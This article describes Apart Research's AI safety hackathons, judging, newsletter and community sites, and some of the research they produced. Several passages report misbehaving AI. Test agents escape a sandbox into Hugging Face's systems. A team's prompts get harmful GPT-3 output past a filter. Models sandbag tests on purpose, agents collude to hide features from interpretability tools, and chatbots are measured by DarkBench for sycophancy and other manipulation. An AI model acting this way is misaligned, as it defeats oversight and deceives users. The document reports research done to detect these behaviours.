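# Apart Research's hackathons, newsletter and community channels

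## Apart Research and how its weekend hackathons work

Apart Research is a nonprofit in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Esben Kran founded it in 2022. It is best known for its Sprints, weekend research hackathons in which small teams start work on a safety question on Friday and submit a short research report on Sunday night. Anyone can join for free. In their first years, the events were called Alignment Jams, after "alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend.

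As of late 2026, Apart also has a research division that studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI. It builds benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for measuring and comparing models), tests new models and publishes the findings. The Sprints and the longer Fellowships are field-building programs, which aim to bring more people and skills into AI safety research. Apart's *About* page names eight staff, including the chief executive, Jaime Raldúa Veuthey. Four are research scientists or evaluations engineers, one coordinates the Sprints and one leads the Fellowship.

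Kran ran Apart until 2025, when it ran short of money. Apart later wrote that it should not have based its growth plans on the rise in its funding from 2022 to 2024, which did not continue in 2025. During the fundraiser that followed, Kran became chairman of the board and interim chief executive. Apart told donors that his main task was to find a successor while he built up Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation working on security for advanced AI. By November 2025 Apart was calling him its previous CEO. He still sits on the board, with Buck Shlegeris, Mathias Kirk Bonde and Finn Metz.

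Apart's other outlets are a weekly newsletter with a video series, a website called AI Safety Ideas where people share research questions, a Discord server and a YouTube channel. LessWrong's *Apart Research* list, which collects the forum's posts by and about Apart, includes both the newsletter and AI Safety Ideas in October 2022, a few weeks after the first hackathon.

### From Alignment Jams to Sprints

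Apart announced its first event, the *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, on 12 September 2022, for the weekend starting on the 30th. Participants would study language models the way a cognitive psychologist studies people, by trying different inputs and observing the outputs without examining the models' internals. The idea came from a post by Shlegeris, now on Apart's board. People signed up through itch.io, a site for independent video games that also hosts game-making contests called jams, which is probably where the name came from. They worked in groups of two to six in Gathertown, an online meeting space. Apart also wanted to test whether hackathons yield real research results, give participants research experience, and could draw many more people into the field.

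Kran's *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022) records 15 participants, seven projects, 44 hours of work and $2,000 in prizes at the first hackathon. One team wrote 123 prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The team rated 115 of the answers as dangerous, while OpenAI's own filter flagged only 22. Kran noted that the team had no systematic way of generating its prompts, so the results apply only to those 123 prompts, not to the filter in general. A weekend is about long enough to ask a clear question and make data by hand, but the obvious next step would take more time.

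Accounts differ on when the series began, but late September 2022 is the better answer because it comes from forum posts written at the time. The September announcement already used the name "Alignment Jam", and Kran posted the results on 10 October. Apart Research's 2023 funding request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, dates the Alignment Jams from November 2022. Apart may have counted from the next event, which was held that month and covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network.

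The early hackathons focused on AI models themselves. Apart held one on interpretability in November and one on testing AI systems in December. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Kran wrote up the results of two interpretability events, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* list. Apart added a governance hackathon in spring 2023. Renan Araujo ran a local site for it with about 30 participants, as part of a talent programme for Brazilian university students, and called it an "ideathon". In his comment on the funding request, he wrote that he could not have managed such an event alone because finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work. Apart supplied those centrally, so he only had to provide the room. The hackathons' name changed gradually, and around the end of 2023 Apart Research was using both "Research Sprints" and "Alignment Jams".

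By 2024, partners were shaping many of the hackathon topics. A Sprint on AI and democracy that May ran online and in nine places at once, including Copenhagen, Hanoi and Cape Town, according to Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*. In June, Apart held a hackathon on detecting deception with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, opened the event, and 189 people attended, according to Kran and Vaidheeswaran's *Finding Deception in Language Models* (2024).

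Apart's 2026 hackathons covered topics well beyond the workings of a single model. In January, Apart held one on manipulation, coordinated with the organisers of a workshop at an AI safety conference in Paris. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects. The best teams showed posters at the workshop in February. Apart held the biosecurity hackathon on 24–26 April with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. A Sprint in September was about responding to AI incidents. Another in November was about "swarms", large groups of AI agents that coordinate with each other, and Apart organised it with the AI Alignment Foundation in partnership with the company AE Studio.

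Demand from partners and the news seem to drive the choice of topic. In its November 2025 appeal for donations, Apart Research said that other organisations can commission a hackathon on a subject they care about, to see which ideas and people it attracts. It also claimed that it can launch programmes in emerging areas within weeks. The September 2026 Sprint supports this fairly well, as it came about two months after the incident that prompted it. The next one, on 11–13 December with the security lab Abarian, is about telling an AI agent acting alone from one that a human is steering. That question came up in practice in 2026, when a software contributor who caught an agent's attack assumed that a malicious human was closely directing it.

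### One event from sign-up to invitation

Apart ran the AI Incident Response Sprint with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, from 11 to 13 September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and spent days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Participants had a weekend to turn the public evidence about this intrusion into response methods for defenders and regulators, according to the listing for the Toronto site, *AI Incident Response Sprint* (allai.events, 2026). They needed no background in incident response. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026), one of the judges, reports 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. That is roughly four sign-ups per entry, but a whole team can submit one entry, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people dropped out.

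The sign-up form for the December Sprint, on the page for Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), requires a name, an email address and a location. Optional questions cover the person's job, their reasons for joining, a rough project idea and their experience of AI safety, on a scale from none to published work. If someone signs up through a friend's link and wins a prize, Apart pays the friend the same amount.

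**Talks and starter material.** Speakers introduce the topic shortly before the weekend or on its first evening. For a governance hackathon at the end of January 2026, Meetup listed four talks between Wednesday morning and Friday evening, by people from CeSIA, SaferAI, Lucid Computing and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Apart also provides reading lists, report templates and, for technical topics, working code. Kran described the aim of the starter code in a November 2024 comment on *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, a post by Yixiong, co-director of the AI safety student group at Georgia Tech. Ideally, participants can copy the code, run two commands and have something they could submit, so that a small change makes it an original project. Kran wrote that people rarely if ever abuse this by submitting the template unchanged.

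Some participants arrive without a team. Apart tried several ways of matching them and found that shared ideas work better than similar backgrounds. People brainstorm before the event, post their ideas online and form groups around them, and Apart also holds matching sessions. For the September Sprint, the Toronto organisers offered a form for anyone who wanted a partner. Toronto was a Hub, a local venue where people take part in person, though its listing used the older term "jam site".

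Kran prefers a weekend because people who are free only then stay away from longer events, expecting to lose to those who can also work on weekdays. He said that participants given three weeks put in less time than they would in a single weekend, and that one day is too short for an original pilot study. Many teams have no working code on Sunday morning, and some of them still win. These claims rest on his experience as an organiser, not on figures, though Yixiong replied that the advice matched what the Georgia Tech group had seen.

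Teams upload their report as a PDF with a title and a short summary, and choose the tracks (sub-topics) it fits. They can add code, slides or a recorded presentation, and must say whether they are interested in publishing the project. In November and December 2026 the deadline was 11:59 pm on Sunday "Anywhere on Earth", meaning in the last time zone to reach that hour.

**Judging and prizes.** Judges score each report and write a critique, which Apart passes to the team without the judge's name. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) page lists $4,000 in prizes across five places for the November event, with $2,000 for the winner. A Hub in Los Angeles also ran its own round, with a live audience vote and another $4,000, and its teams competed in the global round too. December's cash prizes total $8,000.

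For strong teams, an invitation to continue may matter more than the money. In late 2024, Apart added a stage called the Studio between the hackathon and the Fellowship, in which selected teams spend four to six weeks turning a weekend project into a research proposal. The Apart Fellowship, formerly called Apart Lab, is a part-time, remote stage of about four to six months in which a team works towards a paper. On its fellowship page, Apart Research described a slightly longer Studio, with two or three weeks for polishing the hackathon write-up followed by a five-week main programme. If a team's proposal doesn't reach the Fellowship, Apart may still invite reliable members to join another team, according to its *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. The pages for the November and December 2026 Sprints mention only the Fellowship as the next step, so the Studio may no longer be a separate stage.

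Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which an outside organisation sets the research agenda and supplies mentors. People apply to these directly. For example, *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* invited applications by 31 May 2026 for part-time projects with Atlas Computing on making computer-written code secure.

Most participants go no further than the weekend, as Apart intends. It describes its programmes as a funnel and argues that it does more good by concentrating its support on a few teams than by supporting everyone. This approach depends heavily on how well the judges pick those teams.

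### Keeping dangerous projects out of circulation

An open contest on AI risks will sometimes produce a project that could help someone do harm. In 2023 Apart Research told funders that it marked and retracted unsafe projects and talked with the teams about how to proceed. It had dealt with two major cases by then.

For the April 2026 biosecurity hackathon, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues describe a plan to act earlier by reviewing every submission for information hazards (knowledge that is dangerous to spread) before anything went public. The organisers would withhold code or data from open release if it made misuse easier. They also dropped proposed tracks in which participants would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, and added a session on responsible disclosure. The paper predates the event, so it does not report how many projects, if any, the review caught.

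### What the judges score

Apart has changed its scoring several times. In 2022 judges scored five qualities from 1 to 10: usefulness to "AI psychology", novelty, generality, reproducibility, and the strength of the argument that the result mattered for alignment. The last counted double. By late 2024 Kran was describing three usual criteria: progress on the topic, impact on AI safety, and quality or reproducibility.

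Judges at the September 2026 Sprint gave each project three scores from 1 to 5, according to Schipper. Impact Potential & Innovation measures how much the work would matter if it succeeded, Execution Quality how soundly the team did it, and Presentation & Clarity how well the report explains it. A 3 means solid hackathon work, the level Apart expects of a competent team in a weekend. A 5 means exceptional work, and Apart expects no more than about 5 to 10 per cent of projects to earn one on any given score. Teams can read the public rubric before they start. Clear writing now has its own score, which it did not have in 2022 or in Kran's 2024 list. That seems sensible for a contest whose product is a report, but it also means that polish directly affects the result.

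Schipper worried about that, and he also expected his own standard to slip as he judged his eight reports. Apart estimated twenty to thirty minutes for each, including written feedback. He read seven in one long evening and the eighth the next day. Before opening the first report, he copied out the rubric word for word and wrote a fixed list of questions, each of which could count towards only one score. He also derived upper limits from the rubric's wording. For example, a 3 for execution requires a team to acknowledge its limitations, so a report that never did so could not get a 3 unless he wrote down a reason for the exception. For every project, he wrote one sentence on what had earned the score and what had held it back.

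Then he ran a short script that compared the first four reports with the last four. It could print a warning but not change a score.

| Score | Mean of all eight | First four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Potential & Innovation | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Execution Quality | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Presentation & Clarity | 2.88 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

Schipper gave no 5s, which is consistent with the rubric. Only 5 to 10 per cent of projects should get a 5, so he could expect one at most among his eight. He thought two of the eight were sound, which he considered normal for a weekend. The script flagged his presentation score because it had risen by three quarters of a point from the first half to the second. He took this as a sign that his standards had slipped.

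The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. His presentation scores were one 1, one 2, four 3s and two 4s. If those eight scores are split at random into two groups of four, the averages differ by 0.75 or more in 36 of the 70 possible splits, and the second group is higher in 18 of those. The last four reports may just have been clearer. His second reading of the first four is more informative. He reread them with his sentences beside them and found that two of the judgements held, but that he had read the other two too harshly in the first hour. By then he knew what he was looking for, which could have influenced the second reading, but it at least compares each report with the rubric instead of with the reports around it.

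Schipper's record makes it plausible that a careful judge with a good rubric can still mark a report down because they read it early. It is much weaker evidence about how Apart selects teams, since he read only eight of the 234 reports, about 3 per cent, and does not describe how Apart combines the scores or how many judges read each entry. At his workload, about thirty judges could read every report once. He does mention Apart's warning that a team may get no feedback if its assigned judge files no review, which suggests that some teams depend on a single judge. For a team near the cut-off, that judge's reading order could then decide whether the team is invited. With three or four judges reading in different orders, most of the effect would average out.

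## What the archives of the newsletter, videos and community sites show

In early September 2022, a few weeks before its first hackathon, Apart began publishing the ML (machine learning) Safety Updates, a news series about AI safety research. The series lasted about eight months. AI Safety Ideas, the site for research questions, opened to the public in October 2022, but it wasn't in Apart's website menu in late 2026. The Discord server is still in use, mainly for the hackathons. The YouTube channel later added hackathon talks and presentations.

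### The ML Safety Updates

For its first seven weeks, the series consisted only of four-to-six-minute YouTube videos summarising recent research. Apart then added a podcast and an email newsletter, which Kran introduced on LessWrong on 22 October 2022. The first newsletter issue still reads like a presenter's script, with the date at the start and a goodbye until next week.

Apart argued that alignment research was getting hard to follow. It had grown quickly, and a lot of relevant work on subjects such as cybersecurity and AI legislation never reached the forums that people in AI safety read. The existing newsletters were narrow or had lapsed. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which started as a weekly in 2018, had come out only three times so far in 2022. Dan Hendrycks sent out a monthly newsletter on machine learning safety, and BlueDot Impact's newsletter mostly listed opportunities.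 Quintin Pope was already reviewing alignment papers roughly once a week, but there was no short weekly digest that covered events as well as papers.

Kran's announcement also named four ways the series could do harm. It could misrepresent someone's research, a real risk when a small team summarises several papers a week. It could reinforce the field's established ideas at the expense of new ones. A poor account of AI safety could put off machine learning researchers and public officials. The series could also stop, and others might not start a new one because it had existed. Apart opened its drafts to comments so that researchers could correct them, and promised to look beyond the usual forums. It also promised to announce publicly if the series stopped and to ask others to take over.

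The issues give some idea of how the newsletter handled the danger of reinforcing established ideas. The issue of 20 October 2022 led with Katja Grace's arguments against the usual case that AI threatens human survival, followed by a reply from Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein. Issue 27, from April 2023, linked to David Thorstad's criticism of high estimates of AI risk and to an anonymous critique of a large safety lab. The newsletter did cover disagreements, but mostly those among people in and around the field.

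Apart planned to post the weekly updates on LessWrong too. LessWrong's list of Apart posts contains six of them, from 2 December 2022 to 20 January 2023, although the newsletter continued for another three months. They received between 3 and 19 points (the site's weighted count of votes), with a median of 7.5, and nine comments in total. Seven write-ups of hackathon results on the same list received between 8 and 81 points, with a median of 18. Votes are a poor measure of readership, because people can find a digest useful without voting for it, but the updates didn't start much discussion.

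### Inside issue 28

Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28*, from about the last week of April 2023, opens with three longer items. The main one covers a theoretical paper by Wolf, Wies and colleagues, who classify a language model's outputs as well-behaved or ill-behaved. They show that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, and that better aligned models require longer prompts.

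The next item is a study by Sevilla and Erdil, who modelled how people improve on the records for finishing video games quickly and applied the same type of model to 435 machine learning benchmarks. They found plenty of room for improvement and no sign of a slowdown. The third item is about whether researchers should publish interpretability work, since it can help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case, with more caution where a result would speed up AI development much more than it would help alignment.

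The summaries are short but mostly careful, and the introduction is less so. It describes models such as GPT-4 as seeming "impervious to full alignment attempts", while the summary below it adds that the need for longer prompts makes a well-aligned model safer in practice. Someone who read only the introduction would think the result was bleaker than the summary suggests. This is a mild case of the misrepresentation that Kran had worried about, and a weekly deadline could easily lead to it.

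Four brief items follow, on subjects including doctored images that fool neural networks and the text that language models memorise. The issue then lists opportunities: the ARENA training programme in London, a page of job openings and a list of conferences. It ends with an invitation to Apart's next hackathon, on 26 May, about safety benchmarks.

Apart promoted its hackathons in the other issues too. In October 2022 it advertised the new Alignment Jam website and the November event. In the issue for week 14 of 2023, it invited readers to an interpretability hackathon with Neel Nanda and mentioned that promising projects could lead to mentorship through Apart Lab. Issue 27, published just after that event, linked to several of the projects. Between those two issues, Apart sent subscribers a report on the 15 projects from January's interpretability hackathon. Alternating invitations with examples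 of what other beginners had made in a weekend seems a good way to recruit people who doubt they know enough to take part.

It's unclear how many people signed up because of the newsletter. The sign-up form for the December 2026 Sprint, on Apart Research's event page, lists "Email newsletter" as one way someone might have heard about the event, but that could also mean another organisation's newsletter. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, shows subscriber numbers only to paying users, so there is no public figure for the audience's size either.

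### How the newsletter ended

In the week 14 issue, from early April 2023, Apart Research announced that it was leaving YouTube "for a short while" and pointed viewers to the newsletter and the YouTube channel AI Explained. Apart still seemed to be expanding the newsletter, which it had redesigned. It was launching a Spanish edition with help from Aitana and Alejandro, and it invited other readers to help. But it also wrote that there was already too much AI news to list in a single week, and recommended four other news sources. The growing volume of news may be part of the reason the series ended, since it makes a weekly digest harder to write.

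Issue 28, about two weeks later, seems to have been the last. It is the newest entry in Apart's drafts file and was the latest issue on Reletter in June 2026. The directory then listed 31 issues and gave the last one as three years old, though it still described the newsletter as active and weekly. The exact date of issue 28 is uncertain, but its mentions of the team's return from a conference in Stockholm and of a language model study published three weeks earlier suggest late April. The numbering also fits, since 28 weekly issues starting on 20 October 2022 would end on 27 April 2023.

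Apart doesn't seem to have given the public notice it promised. Issue 28 ends with thanks and a reminder to subscribe, and neither the drafts file nor LessWrong's list of Apart posts contains a later announcement. Apart may have told people somewhere less visible, but that would have done little to help anyone looking for a newsletter to take over. It's unclear what happened to the Spanish edition, but since it was a translation, it probably stopped when the English issues did.

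The missing notice probably did little harm, because a partial replacement already existed. Issue 27 had told readers about the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had launched a week earlier. It comes out about every two weeks and reached its 86th issue on 24 November 2026. Apart's series clearly didn't deter the Center from starting its own, but this isn't quite a test of Kran's worry, because Apart's was still running at the time. The Center's newsletter isn't a full substitute for Apart's, which gave most of its space to research papers. Its recent headlines are mostly about companies, governments and security incidents, and it requires no technical background.

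Apart had some kind of mailing list in 2025, when an answer from its side to the forum question *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* counted newsletter subscribers among the people it already kept informed. The answer also included a plan to tell the wider AI safety community more about Apart's work and impact, and warned that this would take about six months to show results. Apart could have used a regular public newsletter to do some of this over the previous two years. In October 2026, the menu on Apart's website had no section for news or a newsletter, so any emails Apart now sends probably go mainly to people who already know it.

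### AI Safety Ideas

AI Safety Ideas began as a spreadsheet. Kran wrote on 31 March 2022, in a comment on the post *There should be an AI safety project board*, that Apart was already collecting feedback on the spreadsheet and had started building a web version. The design resembled Product Hunt, a site where people post new products and vote on them. In October, Kran announced in *AI Safety Ideas* (2022) that the site was open to everyone as an early test version, after four months of on-and-off development and 18 user interviews.

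People could browse research ideas and add their own. Apart had also copied in ideas from public sources such as the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Kran wanted the collection to help solve two problems. Researchers had little besides forum votes to help them choose what to work on, and newcomers had to choose between a part-time course and about three months of full-time research in London or Berkeley. People with jobs, families or visa problems often couldn't do the full-time research. Kran wanted an option that, like the hackathons, took little time and was open to anyone.

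The more ambitious part was a plan for the following six months, in which users would turn an idea into hypotheses and anyone could test one and post the result, even a negative one. Moderators would decide which results to accept. Funders could offer a bounty for testing a particular hypothesis instead of supporting a person or an organisation. Apart planned to add DOIs, the permanent identifiers that academic papers use, for accepted results and reputation scores for users by March 2023. It also planned pages of ideas chosen for a particular purpose, such as the Alignment Jams. A team arriving on Friday without a project could then have picked one from the hackathon's page.

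Kran saw several ways the site could go wrong. It might fail to attract users, or encourage them to work on other people's research agendas instead of developing their own views. Bounties could draw newcomers into work that made AI more capable without making it safer, and users with a shallow understanding of the risks could publish a dangerous idea. As a safeguard, Apart planned to choose administrators by their standing on the Alignment Forum and let them hide a doubtful idea until someone had reviewed it.

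Choosing administrators by their votes on the field's main forum made it harder to broaden the range of ideas on the site. A reader who was new to the field objected that the ideas all followed the same school of thought, which focused on AI that matches or exceeds humans in all areas. He thought this might discourage newcomers who worried about narrower systems, or about conflicts between groups of people using AI. Kran agreed that the site was biased in this way and expected it to remain so for the first few months.

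The planned research market may never have become active. Apart Research's 2023 funding request gave a shorter address for the site, aisi.ai, and credited Kran with developing the site. In July 2025, an opportunities board for people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, still had an entry called *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*. The entry described a tool for collecting research, working together and finding mentors. *What should I do with my machine learning research idea*, a guide for newcomers, recommended using the site's search function to check whether someone else had already had the same idea. Neither description mentions bounties or tested hypotheses. Both are short, so this is only weak evidence that the site survived as a searchable collection of ideas but didn't become a place where people funded and tested them.

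It's unclear whether AI Safety Ideas still runs. Directories often keep listing sites that have closed, and Apart's menu in late 2026 lists the Sprints and Fellowships but not AI Safety Ideas. It's also unclear whether Apart ever built the special pages for hackathons. By 2026, each Sprint page listed its own tracks and open questions, which serves much the same purpose for a single weekend. A central site would have needed people to add ideas and check results all year.

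### The Discord server and the YouTube channel

The Discord server is the hackathons' online venue. According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* page, people could join events there or at a local site, and could ask mentors questions in live sessions on the server. They could also join partway through the weekend. Apart has used Discord for the later stages too, and teams in the Studio could book feedback sessions with staff in one of its voice channels, according to Apart Research's guide for participants. In December 2026, the project submission form still had a field for each team member's Discord username.

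The server is quiet between events, as Apart intends. Kran wrote in a forum comment that there should be little or no interaction between hackathons because people "should be out in the world doing direct work". This aim is unusual for an online community, but it makes sense for an organisation that wants participants to move on to research. But participants who aren't invited to continue after a hackathon can't expect much company on the server until the next one.

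A May 2026 copy of the directory *In-person AI safety communities* nevertheless rates the server, under the name Alignment Jams, as "very active". The two accounts are compatible if most of the activity comes during hackathon weekends, when hundreds of people may be working at once. The entry doesn't give a member count, which would be a poor measure of activity anyway because people join the server for one weekend and then stop using it.

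Apart's YouTube channel also came to depend on the hackathons for content. In April 2023 Apart wrote that it was leaving YouTube, but it apparently meant only the weekly news videos, because the next numbered newsletter linked to a YouTube page for the interpretability hackathon's project presentations. The presentations gave teams an audience beyond the judges and showed future participants what a weekend project looked like.

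The channel also carried talks by outside speakers. On 7 January 2024, Paul Bricman, whose company Straumli was about to start testing AI models commercially, posted a video and outline of his talk on infrastructure for AI safety to LessWrong. In a comment, Kran thanked Bricman and disclosed that Straumli had donated the prize money for Apart's governance hackathon. Kran added that none of it went to him or to Apart. The disclosure was useful because the talk let a sponsor present its business to people who might become its customers or staff. Viewers who found the video on YouTube may not have seen the comment.

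## The research that came out of the hackathons and fellowships

For most weekend reports, the judges' scores and comments are the only review. Some teams also write a post about their project for LessWrong or a similar forum. Nobody reviews the research before a post appears, but readers can question it in the comments. A few teams spend months on a paper, usually with Apart's help in the Studio or the Fellowship, and submit it to a conference or a conference workshop. Outside researchers then peer-review the paper and decide whether to accept it. They are usually stricter for a conference's main programme than for a workshop, which often takes unfinished work.

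### A neuron for the word "an"

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (February 2023), by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, has the most votes of any post on LessWrong's list of Apart posts, with 143 points and 23 comments. It extends their winning entry from an interpretability hackathon that Apart had held the month before. Miller and Neo wanted to know how GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between "a" and "an". The model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so it has to choose before it has produced the word that follows.

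They had trouble finding a sentence where GPT-2 would predict "an". The one they settled on describes someone who picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something. GPT-2 gave "an" a 64 per cent probability as the next word. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, it rated "a" more likely.

They then used a method called activation patching. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) on the apple sentence, ran the lemon sentence, and swapped in the apple activations for one part of the network at a time. If a swap pushes the model back towards "an", that part matters for the choice. To measure the effect, they took D, the model's score for "an" minus its score for "a", and calculated how much of the difference between the two sentences the swap restored:

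recovery = (D after the swap − D for lemon) / (D for apple − D for lemon)

Swapping all the neurons in layer 31 recovered 49 per cent of the difference, and swapping only neuron 892 recovered 50 per cent, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing overall. Miller and Neo then ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more strongly neuron 892 activated, the more often the model predicted "an", and at the highest activations it always did.

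This explains part of how GPT-2 produces "an", but not how it predicts that the next word will start with a vowel. Miller and Neo wrote that they still had no full answer. They also looked for neurons tied to other words. Their neuron for "though" also predicted "however", but a stricter search found five neurons that each matched a single token well.

The project had some expert review even before the forum post. Apart's results post, *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits*, includes Neel Nanda's comments on the weekend report. He was surprised that the method worked, because he hadn't seen anyone seriously apply patching to single neurons, and he wanted to see the result replicated on other models. On the forum, a reader noticed that the neuron seemed to account for only about 0.4 of a difference of roughly 1.5. Miller and Neo replied that the two graphs used different scales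 and added an explanation to the post. Such checks are useful, but they depend on who happens to read a post. GPT-2 was already an old model in 2023, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest, as an early example of what a hackathon entry could become within a few weeks.

### Adding noise to catch a model that underperforms

The project that developed furthest beyond a weekend experiment began at the June 2024 hackathon on deception. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is a problem for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Cameron Tice, Philipp Kreer, Fedor Ryzhenkov, Nathan Helm-Burger and Prithviraj Shahani won the hackathon with a way to detect it that takes few resources.

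They added random noise to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and retested it as they increased the noise. An ordinary model should only get worse. But the team guessed that underperforming on purpose is more complicated than answering normally, so noise should disrupt it first, and a sandbagging model's score would rise before it fell. *Finding Deception in Language Models* reports this rise in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small.

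In those first experiments, the team had told the models to underperform. According to a later comment under the results post, the test also worked on models the team had trained to underperform. The method couldn't restore a model's full ability, so the team was developing it as a warning sign rather than a measure of what a model can do. Another reader objected that a model trained to withstand noise might not show the effect. That objection seems serious if a developer is deliberately hiding a model's abilities, but less so if the model started sandbagging without anyone intending it.

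The team, which had grown from five people to eight, presented the next version as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, describes the method as working on any model whose weights the tester can access. The need for that access is its main practical limit, because an outside tester who can only chat with a company's model can't use it.

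A year later, about eighteen months after the hackathon, the work reached the conference's main programme. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) kept the central result that noise can bring out abilities a sandbagging model is hiding. The paper has ten authors, including all five members of the weekend team and Clement Neo, who had worked on the "an" neuron. Apart wrote in August 2024 that several of the top eight projects were continuing in the Fellowship, and this was almost certainly one of them.

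Teams can share a result with other researchers much faster than that. Another top entry in June 2024 was about AI agents that fool automated tools for labelling what a model's internal features mean. A post on the same subject, *Deceptive agents can collude to hide dangerous features in SAEs*, was on LessWrong by mid-July and was probably a follow-up. The manipulation hackathon of January 2026 led to workshop posters within weeks, but the hackathon had a link with the workshop's organisers, so the posters are probably weaker evidence of quality than a paper that passed ordinary peer review.

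### DarkBench

Apart's best-known paper, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), introduced a benchmark for measuring chatbot behaviour similar to "dark patterns". The term comes from research on websites and apps, and refers to design tricks that push people into doing things they didn't intend, often for the company's profit. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper as an oral, a talk slot given to a small share of papers.

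The project started at a Sprint, according to the paper's acknowledgements and VentureBeat's *Darkness rising*. Jord Nguyen, Akash Kundu and Sami Jawhar submitted the weekend report in May 2024. By June, a longer version had three more authors, including Kran, so the team had more senior help than most entries get. Apart also paid for the computing. Even with this support, the project took about a year to get from the weekend to the conference.

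The researchers wrote a description and some example prompts for each of six categories, then had language models produce more prompts in the same style. They checked the new prompts and reworded some. They put the resulting 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, which produced 9,240 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged every answer, in some cases judging their own. To check these AI judges, three people labelled 1,680 of the conversations.

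The last column of the table shows how well the AI judges agreed with the human ones. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. The range covers the three AI judges.

| Category | What the chatbot does | Average rate | Range across models | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes a text's meaning while rephrasing or correcting it | 79% | 52–94% | 0.42–0.56 |
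| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship | 77% | 41–97% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person or something other than a chatbot | 35% | 1–76% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favours its own developer's products | 29% | 1–64% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 1–32% | 0.27–0.73 |

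Across all categories, the judges found dark patterns in 48 per cent of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, at 30 per cent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61 per cent.

The most striking figure, 79 per cent for sneaking, is also one of the least reliable, because people and AI judges often disagreed about whether a rephrased sentence had changed its meaning. That is much harder to judge than whether content is harmful. The AI judges may also favour models from their own developer. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini flagged less brand bias in Google's models than the other two judges did, and they used three judges partly to limit this problem.

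The choice of judge also affects the overall rates. Another set of annotations in the paper's appendix gives much lower figures, such as 16 per cent instead of 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 45 instead of 61 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rank in the same order in both sets, apart from ties, so DarkBench seems better at comparing models than at measuring how often any one of them manipulates people.

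The authors wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, which is another reason not to read the rates as everyday frequencies. In one prompt, a user who has had a terrible day asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while. Many people would want a warm answer, but it could easily count as user retention. The authors also couldn't test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which might raise or lower the rates. Their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products goes beyond the evidence. The benchmark measures only what models answer, and a model could learn to favour its developer from its training data without anyone intending it.

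Researchers outside Apart have since extended the benchmark. Liu, Jing and colleagues, from two Chinese universities, published *DarkBench+* in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. They thought existing benchmarks covered too few kinds of dark pattern and neglected reasoning models and differences between languages.

There is less evidence that the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models, uses DarkBench. The evidence comes from Apart Research's own appeal for donations in November 2025, which listed the Office among the users of Apart's work. About DarkBench specifically, Apart said only that the paper led to an invitation for Kran to help the Office with tests for manipulation. The invitation shows interest, but it doesn't show that the Office runs the benchmark.

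*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an independent study for the Commission's research centre, described testing for harmful manipulation as being at an early stage. It gave several examples of relevant benchmarks, but DarkBench wasn't one of them. The list was only a selection, and the Office could use tools that an outside expert doesn't mention, so the omission is only weak evidence of whether the Office uses DarkBench. It does suggest that DarkBench hadn't become a standard reference in European policy work by mid-2025.

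### A test of hacking skills from 2024

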